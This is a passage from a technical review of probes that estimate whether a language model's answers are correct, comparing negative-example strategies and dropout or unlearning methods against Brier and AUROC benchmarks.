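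Even a probe that passes these tests may measure how well known a subject is. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, the highest scores went to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, whom any model would know. A researcher can check whether a probe also tracks what its own model knows by testing it, as Kadavath and colleagues did, on questions that this model gets right and a comparable one gets wrong, and vice versa.

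It is better to remove the cue before training. Ahdritz and colleagues balanced the two labels and the tokens that came just before the one being predicted, so that a probe could not use either to guess the label. For pooled questions, the equivalent is to take equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each dataset. In the example above, that leaves 60 easy questions and 800 hard ones, and knowing the dataset no longer helps predict whether an answer is right. The resulting confidence is centred on 0.5, so it needs correcting afterwards.

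If the model makes no errors on the easy questions, balancing right and wrong answers removes all of those questions. Adding them back would teach the probe to treat any answer to a similar question as right. The borrowed errors therefore have to come with right answers from the same datasets, and the researcher can't train the probe on their own questions.

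## Unanswerable questions and false statements as negative examples

A researcher can write negative examples instead of looking for the model's errors. One way is to ask questions nobody could answer, such as whether a coin the user has just tossed landed on heads. Another is to write false statements and have the model read them. Both kinds of example are easy to produce, and researchers can still make them as models improve.

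The label 0 then means that a question has no single answer or that a sentence is false, rather than that the model made a mistake. A probe trained on such labels is useful only if the model's hidden states on these examples resemble its hidden states when it makes its own mistakes. The coin question is also a flawed negative example, because a model that guesses heads is right half the time, so the correct confidence is 0.5 instead of 0.

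### Ambiguous questions

Hager and colleagues tested a version of this idea with AmbigQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia topics that annotators labeled as ambiguous or unambiguous. They trained probes to predict these labels on 1,000 of the questions, then used the probes to predict whether their three models' answers to GPQA and MMLU-Pro questions were right.

| Test set | Model | Position | Brier, base | Brier, ambiguity | AUROC, base | AUROC, ambiguity |
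|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Llama-8B | before | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.550 | 0.552 |
| GPQA | Llama-8B | after | 0.494 | 0.358 | 0.685 | 0.435 |
| GPQA | Phi-4 | before | 0.312 | 0.428 | 0.502 | 0.517 |
| GPQA | Phi-4 | after | 0.396 | 0.404 | 0.591 | 0.510 |
| GPQA | Gemma-12B | before | 0.663 | 0.257 | 0.466 | 0.558 |
| GPQA | Gemma-12B | after | 0.598 | 0.546 | 0.486 | 0.549 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-8B | before | 0.552 | 0.365 | 0.558 | 0.598 |
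| MMLU-Pro | Llama-8B | after | 0.423 | 0.332 | 0.741 | 0.559 |
| MMLU-Pro | Phi-4 | before | 0.219 | 0.290 | 0.636 | 0.558 |
| MMLU-Pro | Phi-4 | after | 0.265 | 0.278 | 0.683 | 0.576 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-12B | before | 0.453 | 0.357 | 0.467 | 0.451 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-12B | after | 0.387 | 0.348 | 0.732 | 0.684 |

The Brier score improved in all eight settings with Llama-8B and Gemma and got worse in all four with Phi-4. But all twelve ambiguity probes scored worse than 0.25, the score a probe would get by always outputting 0.5.

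The largest gain, for Gemma's before-answer probe on GPQA, came from lower average confidence. The ECE fell from 0.667 to 0.134. If the base probe was overconfident at every level, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy contributed about 0.445 of its Brier score, and the remaining error contributed 0.218. For the ambiguity probe, that gap contributed at most 0.018, but the remaining error was at least 0.239. The ambiguity probe's scores were lower and more varied, but they didn't match the right and wrong answers well enough to offset the extra variation.

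The ambiguity labels don't tie a probe's average confidence to the model's error rate. On the training questions, average confidence tends towards the share of questions that are unambiguous. On GPQA, it depends on how much the questions resemble ambiguous trivia. If the before-answer probes were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence on GPQA was about 0.75 for Llama-8B (model accuracy 0.25), 0.98 for Phi-4 (0.55) and 0.46 for Gemma (0.32). Phi-4's probe apparently classified nearly all GPQA questions as unambiguous. They may well be, but that doesn't help predict whether the model will answer them correctly.

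The after-answer probes lost most of their ability to rank answers. Their average AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55, while that of the before-answer probes stayed near 0.53. Ambiguity is a property of the question, so these labels don't teach a probe to use the information the model's answer adds. Hager and colleagues write that the AUROC fell below chance in three settings, but their table shows only two: Llama-8B's after-answer probe on GPQA (0.435) and Gemma's before-answer probe on MMLU-Pro (0.451), where the base probe was already below chance. With only 198 GPQA questions, 0.435 is still compatible with guessing.

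Hager and colleagues conclude that recognising ambiguity is too different from recognising errors for a probe trained on the first to work on the second. That is plausible, but their experiment also changed the subject from trivia to advanced science. Training a probe on whether the models answered the same AmbigQA questions correctly would show how much of the failure comes from the labels. Ambiguous questions also differ from unanswerable ones. "Who won the World Cup final?" has many possible answers, and a model that picks a year may well name the right winner.

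### Questions that a passage doesn't answer

A question can also be unanswerable because the accompanying text lacks the answer. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave a passage and a question about it to three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. To make the unanswerable cases in Natural Questions difficult, they paired each question with the most similar paragraph not marked as containing the answer.

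For each model and dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the answer, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. They measured success by F1, which combines precision and recall for the unanswerable questions into one score from 0 to 100. The table gives the range over the three models. The last column shows the F1 of a classifier that calls every question unanswerable, calculated from the make-up of the test sets.

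| Dataset | Model's own replies | Own replies, with a hint | Probe | Always "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3–46.3 | 85.4–92.3 | 82.8–90.4 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7–21.8 | 83.9–85.6 | 85.5–87.3 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8–17.1 | 54.1–74.7 | 75.5–78.3 | 57.4 |

The models usually invented an answer when the passage had none, yet the probe could often detect from the hidden state that the answer was missing. Slobodkin and colleagues also removed the information that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in one model's hidden states. The F1 of that model's own replies on SQuAD fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the model used this information to recognise unanswerable questions.

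The probe's advantage is smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. The baseline was probes on the model's first layer, which scored between 15 and 48, well below a classifier that always answers "unanswerable". The paper also reports that probes trained on one dataset did worse on the others but still scored well above the first-layer probes, which is a low standard. A hint in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable worked about as well as the probe on two of the datasets and needed no training, though it lowered performance on answerable questions by 7 to 8% on average.

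These probes detect whether the passage contains the answer. Slobodkin and colleagues labeled a question answerable if the passage contained the answer, even when the model got it wrong, and they scored the correctness of the models' answers separately. Such a probe could warn that a search tool had returned the wrong document. It is less useful on GPQA, where there is no passage and the model fails because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. Slobodkin and colleagues leave questions without a passage to future work.

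### Statements written to be false

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses false statements instead of questions. Azaria and Mitchell made most of the statements from tables of facts. For example, a table of chemical elements gives the true statement that the atomic number of hydrogen is 1, and using the number from another row gives the false statement that it is 34. They did the same for cities, inventions, animals and companies. For a sixth topic, they had ChatGPT write well-known scientific facts and their opposites. The set contains 6,084 statements, about half of them true.

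The language model only reads each statement, so training doesn't require it to make mistakes. A small neural network predicts whether the statement is true from the hidden state at the last token. This is the original version of SAPLMA, the classifier that Li and colleagues trained on graded answers for their benchmark. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning the facts of one topic. Using hidden states from the best layer, its accuracy averaged 0.83 for Llama 2-7B and 0.71 for OPT-6.7B, an older model.

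For Llama 2-7B, accuracy was 0.92 on cities but only 0.69 on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the model's training data included more about cities. If so, the method works best on facts that the model knows well, and it suits a researcher whose questions are all easy or memorised.

Using false statements as negative examples may also limit the method. A false statement about a familiar fact contradicts something the model has learned. When the model makes its own error, there may be no contradiction to detect, because it may have learned nothing about the subject or learned the false version. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true.

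Azaria and Mitchell also tested their classifier on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B. It ranked true sentences above false ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76 for the 28th layer, but its accuracy was only 0.64. It classified about 70% as true, although only 48.6% were. Choosing a new threshold on 30% of the sentences raised the accuracy on the rest to 0.71. The new threshold averaged 0.88, far above the usual 0.5. Setting it required sentences from the model that had been labeled as true or false, including false ones.

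### More realistic falsehoods

Many of the written falsehoods are easy to spot. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) gives the example of a flying zebra, which a language model would be unlikely to write. The paper reproduces Azaria and Mitchell's results and then adds two harder tests.

For the first, they inserted every alternative value from the table into each sentence and measured the perplexity of each result, which is how unexpected the text is to a model. They dropped a fact if its true sentence wasn't in the tenth with the lowest perplexity, since the model probably didn't know that fact. For each remaining fact, they drew a false sentence from those whose perplexity was less than 10% above the true sentence's. This changed the false symbol for tantalum from Cs to Tm, for example.

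For the second, they had each model answer trivia questions ten times in full sentences, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. They kept only questions that the model got right about half the time, because they assumed it had some knowledge of these facts. One such question produced both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". They repeated this with questions from SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA.

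The table gives accuracies for the 16th layer of Llama 2-7B, averaged over topics or over two random splits of the data. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Test sentences | Trained on Azaria and Mitchell's statements | Trained on the same kind of sentence as the test |
|---|---|---|
| More plausible false statements | 0.745 | 0.769 |
| The model's answers, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.562 | 0.535 |
| The model's answers, TruthfulQA | 0.508 | 0.517 |

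Plausible falsehoods lowered the original classifier's score only moderately, by about nine points from the 0.832 it scored on the original statements for the same five topics. Training on the more plausible statements recovered little of this loss, perhaps because there were only 1,570 of them, compared with 5,472 originals.

The classifier did much worse on the model's own answers. Servedio and colleagues conclude that such probes generalise poorly to text that a model writes. But the written training statements may not be the cause, since classifiers trained on the model's own answers did no better. On the trivia answers, even a classifier trained on the same kind of sentence reached an average accuracy of only 0.594 at its best layer.

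The choice of questions probably explains part of this, because keeping only questions that the model gets right half the time removes the differences in difficulty that an uncertainty probe could use. In some of the examples that Servedio and colleagues print, right and wrong answers to the same question get similar scores. One classifier gave low scores to three dates for South Korea's first Grand Prix, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.18, although the second was right. It gave 0.79 to the true statement that Roquefort comes from sheep's milk and 0.85 to the false statement that it comes from cow's milk.

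The test is therefore much harder than ordinary use, where some questions are easy for the model and others are not. But it shows that these classifiers can barely tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Both models are also small and date from 2022 and 2023. Other probes have done better on text from language models. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) reports that its probes generalised to model outputs unlike the training data.

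### Invented names and recent events

Questions about people who don't exist, or about events after the model's training ended, are closer to questions whose answers the model never learned. A researcher could ask where an invented novelist was born. Any town the model names is wrong, so nobody has to check the answers. Azaria and Mitchell describe a similar situation with a real place. A model that has begun a sentence with "Tiztoutine has a population of" must finish it with a guess if its training data doesn't contain the figure for this Moroccan town. An invented name should have much the same effect, because the model has no facts about it.

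Uncertainty about events after the end of training is epistemic in the strict sense, since more training would supply the answers. Questions about these events are less reliable negative examples than questions about invented names, because a model can guess correctly who won an election, so someone has to grade the answers. They also go out of date, since the next model may have learned about the events, while a researcher can invent new names at any time.

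The probe could learn to recognise odd spellings or recent dates instead of missing knowledge. Inventing names by combining common first names and surnames would remove the spelling cue. The positive examples should use the same wording as the negative ones. They should also include little-known people whom the model can describe correctly, or the probe may learn only to recognise whether a person is famous.

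The model may also refuse to answer, for example by saying that it has never heard of the novelist. This is a good answer and shouldn't get the label 0. If the researcher labels it 0 anyway, the probe learns to recognise the hidden states that lead to a refusal, but it needs to catch errors where the model does answer. Instructing the model to always name a town would produce wrong answers, but the hidden states might then differ from those in normal use.

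The researcher also decides how many invented names to include, so the probe's average confidence is as arbitrary as it is with ambiguous questions. Even with a well-chosen average, the probe would mainly detect unfamiliar subjects. A model can still make a calculation mistake on a physics problem that contains only familiar terms, and there this probe could be just as overconfident as one trained only on easy questions.

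## Weakening the model with dropout or unlearning

If a model gets every available question right, a researcher can weaken it until it makes mistakes. Hager and colleagues call the result artificial uncertainty. The questions are still easy and have an answer key. The label 0 again means that a model gave a wrong answer, which it doesn't mean for ambiguous questions or written falsehoods. But the mistakes come from a weakened copy, so the method works only if the original model's hidden states look similar when it makes its own mistakes.

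### From a weakened copy to a probe for the original

The researcher copies the model and weakens the copy, either by randomly disturbing its computation (dropout) or by training it away from the right answers (unlearning). The copy answers the easy questions, and the researcher grades its answers. The researcher then trains a linear probe to predict these grades from the copy's hidden states, discards the copy, and attaches the probe to the original, unweakened model, which answers users' questions. In use, the probe takes no more compute than an ordinary one.

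A simple example shows why errors on easy questions might be informative. Suppose the model scores the possible answers and picks the highest. The right answer leads by 4 points on one question and by 1 on another. The original model gets both right, so both labels are 1. Now suppose we weaken a copy of the model by adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 to each lead. The copy fails about 0.4% of the time on the first question and about 25% of the time on the second. Its errors fall mostly where the original model was less confident, and the probe can learn what the hidden states on those questions have in common.

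Too much noise nearly removes this difference. With a standard deviation of 40, the copy would fail on the two questions 46% and 49% of the time, so the labels would be close to coin tosses.

The copy must also stay close to the original because the probe moves from one to the other. Write the copy's hidden state for a question as $h' = h + \delta$, where $h$ is the original's state and $\delta$ is the change due to the weakening. On the original, the probe's total is

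$$w \cdot h + b = (w \cdot h' + b) - w \cdot \delta$$

If $\delta$ is the same for every question, every total shifts equally, which changes the average confidence but preserves the ranking. If $\delta$ varies between questions, the ranking can change too. A copy that wrote gibberish would make many errors, but the probe would learn to recognise gibberish, which the original model never writes.

Even a small change to the model can make the probe underconfident on easy questions, because training pulls the probe's average confidence towards the weakened copy's accuracy rather than the original's. If the copy gets 80% of easy questions right and the original gets 97%, the probe's confidence will be about 17 points too low for the original, unless it assigns higher confidence to the original's hidden states than to the copy's.

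### Dropout in the attention layers

Dropout at rate $p$ sets each entry of a vector to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining entries by $1/(1-p)$, so that each entry's average stays the same. An entry of size $v$ then has a standard deviation of $v\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Hager and colleagues used rates of 0.10 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.14 for Phi-4 and 0.16 for Llama-3.1-8B, which give standard deviations of 33%, 40% and 44% of an entry's size.

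Developers usually use dropout only during training, to keep a network from depending on a few connections. Some researchers leave it on afterwards, ask the network the same question many times, and use the variation in its predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Hager and colleagues use dropout only to produce labels for training the probe. The trained probe then needs just one run of the model, with dropout off.

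The same dropout rate can affect some models much more than others. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2026) tested how well 19 small models judged whether a proposed answer was right. Turning on dropout throughout at a rate of 0.1 lowered their average accuracy on factual questions only from 0.804 to 0.792. But the overall accuracy of one model specialised in question answering fell from 0.735 to 0.497, about what guessing would achieve. The largest model had 355 million parameters, so the figures may not apply to large language models, but the variation is a good reason to choose the rate separately for each model.

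The position of the dropout also matters. Hager and colleagues got better (lower) Brier scores with dropout in Llama-8B's attention layers than in its feed-forward layers. For the before-answer probe on GPQA, the score was 0.267 with attention dropout and 0.550 with feed-forward dropout, compared with 0.719 for the base probe. On MMLU-Pro, the two dropout scores were 0.252 and 0.397. The gap was much smaller for the after-answer probe, which scored 0.227 and 0.242 on GPQA and 0.219 and 0.233 on MMLU-Pro.

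Hager and colleagues explain this by the order of computation. Noise that enters earlier passes through more of the model's normal processing, so the resulting state should look more like real uncertainty. This is plausible within a single block, where attention comes first, but the blocks repeat, so feed-forward dropout in an early block still enters before attention dropout in a late one. The two kinds of dropout may also weaken the model by different amounts. In the small models that Caiado and Hahsler tested, a dropout rate of 0.6 lowered accuracy on factual questions to 0.538 when applied to the feed-forward layers and to 0.588 when applied to the attention layers. Comparing weakened copies that make equally many errors would separate the effect of where dropout is applied from the effect of how much it weakens the model.

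### Unlearning by gradient ascent

Unlearning means training a model to lose something it has learned, usually to remove private data or dangerous knowledge. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. It changes the weights $\theta$ in small steps that increase the loss $\ell$ on the right answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x, y;\, \theta_t)$$

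The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Each step makes the right answer a little less probable, until another answer is more probable.

The number of steps matters a lot because forgetting speeds up. In a simple model with a single adjustable score $z$, the probability of the right answer is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and each step of size 1 lowers $z$ by one minus that probability. Starting from 0.999, as with a memorised answer, the probability takes about 995 steps to fall to 0.9, but only about ten more to fall to 0.5. A real model has billions of weights, and changes made for one question affect others, but the example suggests how a copy could go from almost unchanged to badly damaged within a few steps.

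Hager and colleagues unlearned only the SciQ half of their training questions. For Llama-8B they adjusted all the weights for 1,000 steps, with a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-8}$. For Gemma and Phi-4 they trained only small LoRA matrices for 600 steps, with learning rates of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $7 \times 10^{-6}$ respectively.

They chose gradient ascent after a small comparison on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 200 GPQA questions and 200 ARC questions set aside for validation.

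| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base probe | 0.687 | 0.230 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 0.748 | 0.077 |
| Gradient ascent, LoRA | 0.741 | 0.169 |
| NPO | 0.611 | 0.266 |
| RMU | 0.679 | 0.172 |

Representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states of the questions to be forgotten towards a random direction. A probe trained on these states could learn to detect that direction, which has no meaning in the original model. Even so, RMU did surprisingly well on calibration, with an error close to that of LoRA gradient ascent, although its ranking was no better than the base probe's.

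NPO, or negative preference optimization, compares the copy with the original. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability that the copy gives to the right answer minus the one that the original gives to it. NPO minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta\Delta}\big)$$

The NPO loss flattens as $\Delta$ becomes very negative, so it pushes the copy less once the copy has forgotten an answer, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing. NPO was the only method that made calibration worse, even though this flattening seems useful for keeping the copy close to the original.

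The difference could come from NPO's learning rate rather than its loss, since the rate was about 13 times that of gradient ascent on all weights. For the mild forgetting that the method needs, NPO's loss pushes almost as gradient ascent does. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in this comparison, the push is still 54% of its initial strength when $\Delta$ reaches −10, at which point the right answer is about 22,000 times less probable than before. The comparison is a fair reason to use gradient ascent here but weak evidence that NPO can't work.

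It also relied on graded GPQA questions, which the method's intended users don't have. They can apply the finished recipe to another model without such questions if the same choice is still best for that model. For Gemma and Phi-4, however, Hager and colleagues used the LoRA version, which had more than twice the calibration error of full gradient ascent in the small comparison. The results for these two models may therefore understate how well unlearning can work.

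An unlearned copy may also still hold the fact it was meant to forget and only have become less likely to state it. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) concludes that removing knowledge from the original training remains a challenge and needs more research. Hager and colleagues don't require complete forgetting, since they want only to make the copy less certain, but a model that still holds a fact may be in a different state from one that has never seen it.

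### Choosing the strength without hard questions

A researcher with graded hard questions could weaken the model by several different amounts and keep the probe with the best Brier score. Hager and colleagues instead train a probe at each strength, apply it to 500 easy SciQ questions, and keep the one whose outputs have the highest standard deviation. This rule requires no hard questions or labels. They chose their three dropout rates from a range of 0.02 to 0.20.

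The idea has some appeal. A probe trained on the original's answers gives nearly 1 to everything, so its outputs hardly vary. A probe trained on a copy that gets everything wrong gives nearly 0 to everything and doesn't vary either. A useful probe must lie somewhere in between. For a perfectly calibrated probe there is even an exact relation between variance and the Brier score:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = a(1-a) - \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

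As before, $a$ is the model's accuracy and $p$ is the probe's confidence. Among calibrated probes, the one whose confidence varies most therefore has the best score.

The relation fails for probes that are not calibrated. A probe that output 0 or 1 at random, each half the time, would have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible, and the rule would rank it above every other probe. Its Brier score would be 0.5 on any dataset, twice that of a probe that always outputs 0.5. The formula also limits how much a good probe's outputs should vary, while the selection rule does not. If the model gets 97% of the easy questions right, a calibrated probe's outputs on them can't have a standard deviation above 0.17, because its Brier score would otherwise be negative.

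Something like the random probe could arise in practice. If the copy is so weak that its errors have little to do with the questions, a probe with thousands of weights can still fit 1,000 random labels, and its outputs on new questions will then vary arbitrarily. Searching only over mild weakening makes this less likely, as does short training, which gives the probe less time to fit random labels. The rule is therefore a heuristic that depends on first choosing a sensible range of weakening.

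The evidence for this rule is encouraging but narrow. For Llama-8B, Hager and colleagues found that probes with a higher standard deviation on easy questions tended to have a lower Brier score on their GPQA validation questions. The chosen dropout rates were all below 0.20, so the variance didn't keep rising to the edge of the range. But the rule gives no way to detect when weakening does more harm than good, as happened with Phi-4.

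### Results on hard questions

On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, Hager and colleagues found that dropout improved the Brier score in eleven of the twelve settings and unlearning in ten. The average score across all twelve fell from 0.457 for the base probes to 0.316 with dropout and 0.346 with unlearning. The table shows the largest improvement, a moderate one and a failure.

| Setting | Measure | Base | Unlearning | Dropout |
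|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GPQA, before answer | Brier | 0.719 | 0.490 | 0.267 |
| | AUROC | 0.550 | 0.597 | 0.592 |
| | ECE | 0.728 | 0.546 | 0.275 |
| Llama-8B, MMLU-Pro, after answer | Brier | 0.423 | 0.281 | 0.219 |
| | AUROC | 0.741 | 0.631 | 0.708 |
| | ECE | 0.455 | 0.212 | 0.100 |
| Phi-4, MMLU-Pro, before answer | Brier | 0.219 | 0.225 | 0.241 |
| | AUROC | 0.636 | 0.621 | 0.542 |
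| | ECE | 0.106 | 0.120 | 0.141 |

The gains came mainly from calibration. Llama-8B's before-answer probe was overconfident on GPQA at every level of confidence. Dropout lowered its average confidence from about 0.975 to about 0.52, closer to the model's accuracy of 0.247. The part of the Brier score due to the gap between average confidence and accuracy fell from 0.530 to 0.076, while the rest barely changed, from 0.189 to 0.191.

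AUROC fell in six of the twelve settings with dropout and rose in only four with unlearning. Whether it rose or fell depended largely on where the probe read the hidden state. With dropout, AUROC rose in five of the six before-answer settings and fell in five of the six after-answer settings. The before-answer average was already near chance, so it had little room to fall; it was 0.53 without weakening and 0.54 with dropout. The after-answer average fell from 0.65 to 0.63 with dropout and to 0.59 with unlearning. A weakened copy may make kinds of reasoning mistakes that the original doesn't, and a probe that learned to recognise those would be less useful on the original.

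Phi-4's before-answer probe on MMLU-Pro was the only base probe with a Brier score below 0.25, so there was little overconfidence to correct. Dropout and unlearning both made the probe worse.

Improvements in eleven of twelve settings are weaker evidence than they seem. The settings share three models and two sets of questions, so they are not independent tests. One of the improvements, for Phi-4's before-answer probe on GPQA, is only 0.012 on 198 questions, which could easily be chance. Most of the others are too large to be chance.

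### Comparison with a constant

Hager and colleagues compare their probes with each other but not with a constant. On hard questions, none of the base probes beat the best constant, which scores $a(1-a)$. With weakening, probes beat it in two of the twelve settings, both on MMLU-Pro with the probe applied after the answer. For Llama-8B, the dropout probe scored 0.219 and the constant 0.232. For Phi-4, the dropout and unlearning probes both scored 0.206 and the constant 0.218.

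In the other ten settings, giving every question the same number would have worked better than either probe, provided the number was right. Hager and colleagues could fairly reply that nobody knows the right number in their scenario.

Some probes can be beaten by a much rougher guess than others. Missing the true accuracy by $d$ adds $d^2$ to the constant's score. Llama-8B's after-answer dropout probe scored 0.227 on GPQA, which any constant between about 0.04 and 0.45 would match or beat. Someone who expected a small model to do badly on graduate-level science might well pick a number in that range. Gemma's after-answer dropout probe scored 0.531 on the same questions, and any constant below 0.88 would have done better.

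Always predicting 0.5, which requires no knowledge of the accuracy, gives a Brier score of 0.25. The base probes beat this score in one of the twelve settings, the unlearning probes in two and the dropout probes in four. On hard questions alone, then, weakening the model mostly improved the probes without making them better than a constant guess of 0.5.

### The cost on easy questions

A constant prediction of 0.5 would be a poor choice for a model that is mostly asked easy questions. Its Brier score on ARC-Easy would again be 0.25, far worse than that of any probe in the next table.

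| Model | Position | Base | Unlearning | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | before | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.082 |
| Llama-8B | after | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Phi-4 | before | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.119 |
| Phi-4 | after | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-12B | before | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| Gemma-12B | after | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.026 |

Dropout worsened the score in five of six settings, and unlearning worsened it in one. Hager and colleagues point out that in every setting at least one of the two methods matched or beat the base probe. But a researcher has to pick a method before seeing such results, and neither method was always the better one.

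One of the two unlearning rows for Phi-4 may be a copying error. The before-answer and after-answer probes have the same Brier score, AUROC (0.719) and ECE (0.014), and no other pair of rows in the results agrees on all three measures. If one is an error, the true count for unlearning could differ by one.

Dropout harms the probe mostly by making it underconfident, as expected if the probe's average confidence follows the accuracy of the weakened copy. Phi-4's before-answer probe had an ECE of 0.267 on questions where the model's accuracy was 97.9%, so its average confidence was only a little above 0.7. This gap between average confidence and accuracy accounts for about half or more of the probe's Brier score of 0.119.

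Whether dropout is worth using depends on how many hard questions users ask. For Llama-8B's after-answer probe, dropout loses 0.035 on ARC-Easy and gains 0.204 on MMLU-Pro relative to the base probe. If every question were like those in one of these two sets, dropout would beat the base probe once more than about 15% of questions were hard. Unlearning beat the base probe on both sets, and dropout would overtake unlearning at about 37% hard questions.

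Mixing easy and hard questions also makes the comparison with a constant prediction fairer, because a probe scores better if it distinguishes the hard questions from the easy ones. The next table gives Brier scores for after-answer probes on an equal mix of ARC-Easy and MMLU-Pro, calculated from the results on each dataset.

| Model | Base | Unlearning | Dropout | Best single constant | Best constant for each dataset |
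|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.244 | 0.172 | 0.159 | 0.228 | 0.149 |
| Phi-4 | 0.143 | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.119 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.208 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.188 | 0.139 |

The weakened-model probes look much better here. All six beat the best single constant, while all three base probes lose to it. This is the strongest argument for the method in the data, because a deployed probe will get a mix of easy and hard questions. The last column shows the result of predicting from only a question's dataset and the model's accuracy on that dataset. Only Phi-4's unlearning probe beats this baseline, partly because of one of the doubtful rows. The probes may therefore mostly be separating easy questions from hard ones, with little ability to find the errors within each group.

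The before-answer probes did less well on the same mixture. Llama-8B's dropout probe still clearly beat the single constant, scoring 0.167 against 0.228. But the dropout probes for Phi-4 and Gemma did worse than the constant, with Phi-4's scoring 0.180 against 0.141 and Gemma's 0.209 against 0.188.

### Recognising hard questions or lowering confidence everywhere

A probe could improve its score on hard questions just by being less confident about everything. Comparing its average confidence across datasets shows whether it is less confident on hard questions than on easy ones. The table gives estimates of these averages for the dropout probes, based on accuracy and ECE, with the model's accuracy in brackets. The estimates assume that the probes were underconfident throughout on ARC-Easy and overconfident throughout on the hard sets.

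| Model | Position | ARC-Easy | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | before | 0.82 (0.93) | 0.49 (0.37) | 0.52 (0.25) |
| Llama-8B | after | 0.73 (0.93) | 0.47 (0.37) | 0.43 (0.25) |
| Phi-4 | before | 0.71 (0.98) | 0.82 (0.68) | 0.78 (0.55) |
| Phi-4 | after | 0.80 (0.98) | 0.77 (0.68) | 0.79 (0.55) |
| Gemma-12B | before | 0.85 (0.97) | 0.85 (0.53) | 0.91 (0.32) |
| Gemma-12B | after | 0.96 (0.97) | 0.80 (0.53) | 0.86 (0.32) |

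Both of Llama-8B's probes were much less confident on hard questions, and Gemma's after-answer probe was somewhat less confident. The other three probes showed no clear drop in confidence. Phi-4's before-answer probe seems to have been more confident on hard questions than on easy ones, which would explain why it did so badly on the mixture. If the assumption is wrong, the true figures are higher on ARC-Easy and lower on the hard sets, so the probes may have separated easy from hard questions better than these figures indicate. Dropout still seems to have made some probes sensitive to difficulty and only lowered the confidence of others.

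After the answer, unlearning did this more consistently. Under the same assumption, Llama-8B's probe averaged 0.86 on ARC-Easy, 0.58 on MMLU-Pro and 0.55 on GPQA. Gemma's averaged 0.87, 0.70 and 0.65 on the same benchmarks.

Unlearning may also give the probe a shortcut. Because Hager and colleagues unlearned only the SciQ questions, the copy may have failed more often on science than on the everyday questions of CommonsenseQA. A probe could then have learned to be less confident about science in general, which would look like success on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The results on ARC-Easy are some evidence against this, because its questions are also about science and the unlearning probes for Llama-8B and Gemma remained much more confident on them than on the harder sets.

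A probe trained with dropout may learn to recognise the dropout itself. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) applied dropout to one of two sentences in a prompt and asked the model which sentence was affected. Llama-3.1-8B began to do better than chance at rates just above 0.06, and its answers to easy questions about the sentences stayed at least 95% accurate up to a rate of 0.46. Hager and colleagues' rate of 0.16 for this model is between the two, but they applied dropout only in the attention layers, while Fornasiere and colleagues also applied it in the feed-forward layers.

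Fornasiere and colleagues add that a simple probe should easily tell dropout from another kind of noise, so a linear probe can probably detect dropout in the hidden states. Detecting it isn't enough to separate right answers from wrong ones in training, because the copy produced both under dropout. But dropout happens to disturb some answers more than others, and those are more likely to be wrong. A probe that learned to measure the disturbance would predict the copy's errors well but would be useless on the original model, which runs without dropout. This can't explain Llama-8B's lower confidence on hard questions, since that was measured on the original model. For Phi-4, it may still be why the probe learned so little about difficulty.

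We could find out by running the copy on each question many times with different random disturbances and using the share of right answers as the label, as for P(IK). The labels would then depend less on single unlucky runs and more on differences between the questions.

### Replications and related work since May 2026

Hager and colleagues released their preprint in May 2026. No one appears to have independently replicated it by early October, so the evidence for artificial uncertainty still comes from one set of experiments with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Two later papers use similar techniques but do not train on labels.

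*Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) also disturbs the attention layers, but while the model is answering. The method switches off random attention heads in one layer, repeats this several times, and measures how much the resulting predictions disagree. The score is high when the runs give confident but different predictions, which is the usual sign of epistemic uncertainty. This disagreement is itself the estimate, so nothing has to carry over from a weakened copy to the original model. Every answer takes extra computation, though the repeated runs can reuse the computation from the layers below the disturbed one.

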